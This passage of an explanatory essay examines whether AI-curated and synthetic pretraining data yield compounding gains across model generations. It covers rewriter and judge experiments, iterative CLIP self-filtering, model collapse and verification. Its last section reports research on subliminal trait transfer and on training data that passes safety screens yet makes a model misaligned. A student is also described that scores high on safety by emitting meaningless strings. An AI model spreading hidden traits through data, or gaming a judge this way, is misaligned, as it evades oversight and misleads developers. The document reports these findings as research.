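Experiments with generators of different sizes give a rough estimate of how much of a curator's improvement reaches the student. When Roberts and colleagues replaced a 1-billion-parameter rewriter with a 3-billion-parameter one, the smaller student closed at most 22 percent of the gap to the larger one. If equal steps in loss correspond to equal steps in the logarithm of compute, r was at most 0.22 in that experiment. A first gain of 2 would then grow to about 2.4.

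Other results suggest a lower r, which may be close to zero for rephrasing. Niklaus and colleagues found no clear benefit from generators above 1 billion parameters, and Kotha and colleagues found none from training the generator on its source documents.

Small values of r are hard to measure directly. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, rewriting pages as math problems raised the student's score by about 3.5 points. If r is 0.1, a second round would add about 0.35 points, and changing the random seed can move the score by that much.

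These estimates may not carry over to frontier models. They come from students with at most a few billion parameters, and mostly from rephrasing, which is an easy task. REWIRE's harder prompt needed a larger generator than the math prompt did, and only a capable model can produce records of solving difficult software tasks. Each task may also have its own threshold, which for Kotha and colleagues' Llama rewriters was between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Near such a threshold, r could be high for a round or two and then fall.

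### Other reasons for successive models to improve

A small student can improve just by learning from a much stronger teacher. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* that these gains soon level off near the teacher's performance. A company that is behind can therefore improve quickly for several generations by using other companies' models to write its data, but the company with the strongest model can't. Kotha and colleagues ruled out gains from a stronger teacher by using the same model as generator and student.

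Human research also produces gains every year. Niklaus and colleagues' table prompt beat the older Wikipedia-style prompt by 1.7 points with the same 1-billion-parameter generator, so the gain came from people finding a better prompt, not from a model becoming a better curator.

Finally, a curator may be better only because its developer used more compute to train it. Llama 3 would presumably grade pages better than Llama 2, but Meta used almost fifty times as much compute to train the largest Llama 3 model as it did for the largest Llama 2 model. If compute explains the improvement, curation would stop improving when compute stopped growing.

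A clean test of whether data improvements compound across generations would start with two curator models that differ only in the quality of their training data. Each curator would prepare a dataset from the same pages, and the developer would train a new model on each dataset, keeping everything else the same. Any consistent difference between the new models would come from the earlier improvement in data.

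### A finished model as rewriter and judge

Tan and colleagues present their method as one round of a cycle in which a finished model corrects and judges text for training the next one. In the safety experiments, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model both rewrote and judged the text. Training rewarded the rewriter for copying safe passages exactly and for turning unsafe ones into safe, coherent text. In the factuality experiments, which used no rewriter, the Llama 2 model being trained wrote 16 continuations of each passage, and OpenAI's gpt-oss model graded them for quality and invented facts.

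The average factuality score rose from 42.3 to 57.6, a gain of 36.2 percent, and the average safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, a gain of 18.5 percent. The paper describes these as gains over standard pretraining, but they compare the student with itself before the extra training. Compared with models that had the same kind of extra training in the ordinary way, the gains are about 31 percent in factuality and 21 percent in safety.

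The same gpt-oss model also graded most of the factuality tests, which probably favored the student it had helped train. But the student also improved on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't require a judge, from 22.4 to 27.7 on one version and from 35.9 to 42.5 on another.

One comparison suggests that better judges can produce better students. In the experiments on general quality, the student's average score on standard tests rose from 47.6 at the start to 49.6 with the fine-tuned Llama judge and 51.1 with gpt-oss, the stronger judge. The two judges came from different companies and were prepared differently, so ability may not be the only cause of the difference.

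When the team trained a student from scratch, rewriting alone produced most of the safety gain. The safety score was 85.2 with ordinary training, 96.7 with rewrites alone and 97.5 with the best version of the full method. The judge mattered more for writing quality. Against the original Llama 2 model, the student trained only on rewrites won 1.6 percent of comparisons, while the student that also learned from its own judged continuations won 32.4 percent.

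The teachers stayed fixed in all these experiments, and the improved student was never used as a rewriter or judge for a second cycle. Tan and colleagues argue that the student was not just copying a larger model, since its safety-trained version outscored the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the base version had not gone through the later training that taught the judge to follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests.

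### Learning to write from the training corpus itself

Yang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford removed the outside teacher almost entirely. Their method is for a developer who has a fixed set of documents and more compute than one pass through them requires. It has three steps:

1. Find pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. Take a model already pretrained on the documents and train it further to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
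3. Give this model documents from the corpus, have it write new related ones, and train a new model on the real and synthetic documents together.

The second step maximizes the sum of log p(d₂|d₁) over all pairs, where p(d₂|d₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second document given the first. The only outside model is a Qwen embedding model with 600 million parameters, which finds the pairs.

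The results differ from the source text much more than paraphrases would. The model used a forum post comparing coffeehouses in San Diego to write an essay on espresso machines and a promotional article comparing the city with New York.

Yang and colleagues compared this method with repeating the real documents 20 times, and with having up to 20 times as much real text. All the models had 3 billion parameters, and the scores are average accuracy on six sets of questions:

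| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Real text available | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Synthetic text added | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Total training | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
| Score with repetition | 47.7 | 55.4 |
| Score with synthetic text | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Score with more real text | 53.2 | 57.1 |

The synthetic text therefore gave 42 percent of the benefit of more real text in the smaller experiment and 48 percent in the larger one. The loss-based results are less encouraging. On held-out web pages, synthetic text gave about half the possible reduction in perplexity in the smaller experiment, but only a sixth in the larger one.

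The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the writer model and generate its documents. Every student used the same training settings, so the repetition baseline might have improved with stronger weight decay, which Fang and colleagues found helpful when training for ten epochs.

Still, this is good evidence that a model can help its successor without a stronger teacher. The paper's main experiments stop after one round. The writer model in the larger experiment made fewer factual errors, so better models may well write better text. But it had learned from five times as much real text, and none of its improvement came from an earlier round of synthetic data.

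### Experiments with several rounds

In *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) repeated the process over four generations, though with CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They trained the first model on 11.5 million unfiltered pairs from the web. That model scored every pair by how closely the image and caption matched, and they trained a second model from scratch on the best 30 percent. They then used the second model to select a new 30 percent of the full collection for the third, and the third to do the same for the fourth. All four models trained for the same number of steps.

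| Model | What chose its data | Average score on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | No filter | 13.5 |
| Generation 2 | Generation 1 | 14.6 |
| Generation 3 | Generation 2 | 15.4 |
| Generation 4 | Generation 3 | 15.6 |
| Comparison model | OpenAI's much stronger CLIP model | 15.8 |
| One run four times as long | No filter | 18.4 |

The share of data kept did not change after the second generation, so the later gains come from choosing better data. This avoids the flaw in Nait Saada and colleagues' two-round experiment, where the second selection was also much stricter. The improvement from generation 2 to generation 3 is the clearest sign in any of these studies that gains compound.

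The gains shrank quickly, however, from 1.1 points to 0.8 and then 0.2. With three runs per generation, the last gain could easily be chance. Selecting data with OpenAI's model, which is larger and had far more training, added only another 0.2 points. The fourth generation had apparently come close to the limit of this kind of filter.

The process also didn't save any compute. Quadrupling the length of unfiltered training added 4.9 points, or about 2.45 per doubling. At that rate, the improvement from generation 1 to generation 4 was equivalent to using about 1.8 times as much compute, but training all four models took four times as much compute as training one. The process would save compute only if the developer could reuse the final selection for later models.

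The team also tried a version that needs no restarts. One model trains for a while, scores all the pairs, then trains on the best 30 percent twice as often, repeating this over eight rounds. It scored 19.2, while a model trained equally long on everything scored 19.0, a difference well within the noise. A new model trained from the start on the final mixture scored 19.7.

A better model isn't always a better filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues cite one study that found no correlation between how well a model performs and how well it filters data, and another that found a strong correlation when all the filtering models were trained on similar data.

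For language models, the nearest equivalent is SynPro, which retrains its generators each time the student stops improving. Yu and Xiong found that the new rewrites remained useful for longer than a fixed set because the generators shifted toward what the student hadn't learned. For example, the share of simple factual questions among the question-like rewrites rose from 45 to 54 percent. But the student never becomes the generator. Even in the variant without an outside generator, the generator starts from a model trained by simply repeating the data. The results therefore show that adapting the generators to the student helps, but not whether a better student would write better text.

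Some loops used in later training stages do let the student improve its own teacher. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a loop in which a model writes problems, checks them and trains on them over several rounds. The teacher is a running average of the student's parameters, so it improves as the student does. The teacher should then write better problems in the next round, give more accurate guidance and catch more of its own errors. Of the methods described here, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for compounding, but it suits problems with checkable answers much better than ordinary web pages.

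*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) uses no human text for training, so a finite crawl doesn't limit the method. One part of the system searches for small computer programs whose output is useful training data, and another learns to predict that output. The learner's loss on several kinds of natural data fell predictably as the team added compute, even though it had never trained on such data. The researchers call the work an initial proof of concept. The fall in loss is ordinary scaling and doesn't by itself show that gains compound.

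### Model collapse

Repeating the process can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 for the decline they saw when each model in a series was trained on the previous one's output. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) notes that Shumailov's group considered a setting in which the later models had no real data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes the decline to three kinds of error that accumulate over the generations. A model may be unable to represent the text exactly, training may not find the best version of the model, and random sampling may leave out rare information. For example, if one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fossil, a random sample of 1,000 documents has a 37 percent chance of not mentioning it. A model trained on that sample has no information about the fossil to include in its successors'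 training data.

The main reply to concerns about model collapse is that developers keep their real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that adding each generation's text to all the earlier data prevents collapse instead of only delaying it.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each model learns only one number, the average sentence length, and then writes text with that average. Each new sample of text adds a random error with variance v. If every model learns only from the latest sample, the errors add up, and the tenth model's estimate has a variance of 10v. If the models keep all the earlier text, the sample for the kth model makes up only 1/k of its data, which divides that sample's contribution to the variance by k². The total is

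v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds v × π²/6, or about 1.64v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to a wide range of statistical models. Even here, though, the error never falls below its starting value of v. Keeping the real data prevents a disaster, but something else has to make the next model better.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict the reply. It finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. The two sides partly mean different things by "collapse". If half the text comes from a generator whose sentences average two words too long, the student's estimate of sentence length will be one word too long, however much text it reads. That error doesn't grow without limit, but more text of the same kind can't remove it. *Position*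 (2025), which examines the term's meaning, adds that when text accumulates, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data falls toward zero.

Both results are less worrying for rewriting than for text that models write freely. SynPro's generators work from the original pages in every round, so an error in one rewrite doesn't pass into the next. Yu and Xiong grouped documents by meaning and found that 99 percent of the trained generator's rephrasings stayed in the same group as their source, compared with 42 percent for the untrained generator. Unusual text was still somewhat rarer in the rephrasings than in the originals.

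Training on text from an earlier model of the same kind can even help, though the benefit is limited. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* reports that a student improved when it trained on text that such a model had written without any source pages. But a very large ensemble of these students would reach an estimated loss of 3.32, no better than the 3.31 for an ensemble of students trained without that text. Training on rewrites of real pages did lower the estimated loss of a very large ensemble.

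Experiments on collapse also need a control, because any further training changes a model. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares two series of models that start from the same model and train on the same number of tokens. One series trains on its own output and the other on fresh real text, so differences between them come from the source of the text.

### Checking synthetic text before using it

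Selecting among a model's own outputs can turn them from harmful into useful training text. Tan and colleagues trained their student on one of its own continuations per passage, with no judge, and it won only 2 percent of comparisons with the original model. Its safety score was 99.5, the highest of any version, because it wrote meaningless but harmless strings of words. When the student wrote 16 continuations and a judge picked the best and worst for it to learn from, it won 71 percent of comparisons.

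A judge also limits how much the process can improve the models. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) distinguishes near-term improvements from long-term convergence. If a judge accepts only the outputs it scores as correct, each generation moves closer to the judge's own judgments. Once the models reproduce those judgments, including the mistaken ones, further rounds of checking need a better judge to be useful, which again raises the question of how large r is.

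Running a program against good tests, or checking a proof by computer, avoids most of this problem because the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A stronger model can attempt harder tasks under the same check. If r is high anywhere, it is probably in mathematics and code. Most web pages can't be checked this way.

### Errors, tastes and hidden traits

A curator can also pass on its faults. Yang and colleagues found factual errors in 1.8 percent of real documents, compared with 15.1 percent of synthetic documents in their smaller experiment and 8.7 percent in their larger one. Synthetic text made up 37.5 percent of the training data in the smaller experiment and 12.5 percent in the larger. If real and synthetic documents were of similar length, documents with errors made up about 7 percent of the student's training text in the smaller experiment and less than 3 percent in the larger.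 These figures don't measure how many of the errors the student learned, but a writer built from that student would start with some of them.

Some losses come from the data that the filtering model rejects. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that OpenAI's CLIP model is worse at matching images and captions about things that became well known after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. When CLIP filters new data, it is likely to reject the examples that would bring its successor up to date. Partly for this reason, they recommend mixing the filtered data with unfiltered data. A language model that grades web pages could have the same weakness.

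Stylistic preferences can build up in a similar way. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gives higher scores to text in the style of Wikipedia. If a model trained on its selections then graded the next dataset, it might favor that style even more, making ordinary conversation rarer with each generation. Social biases can also build up, which is more serious. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares models trained repeatedly on human-written biographies with models trained on synthetic ones, and reports that synthetic data amplified bias.

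Screening can catch some of this, but in October 2026 Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through unrelated text. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on the lists, another copy of the same model named owls as its favorite animal far more often, although the lists never mentioned owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This is probably because the numbers reflect small peculiarities in the first model's parameters, and learning to imitate them moves the second model's parameters in the same direction only if both models started with nearly the same parameters.

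That condition offers some protection in pretraining, because a new model normally starts from random parameters and often has a different design from the model that curated its data. Llama 2 could pass its visible preferences to Llama 3 through the pages it selected, but probably not hidden ones of this kind. The risk is greater when a developer continues training a model on text that the same model rewrote, as Kotha and colleagues did.
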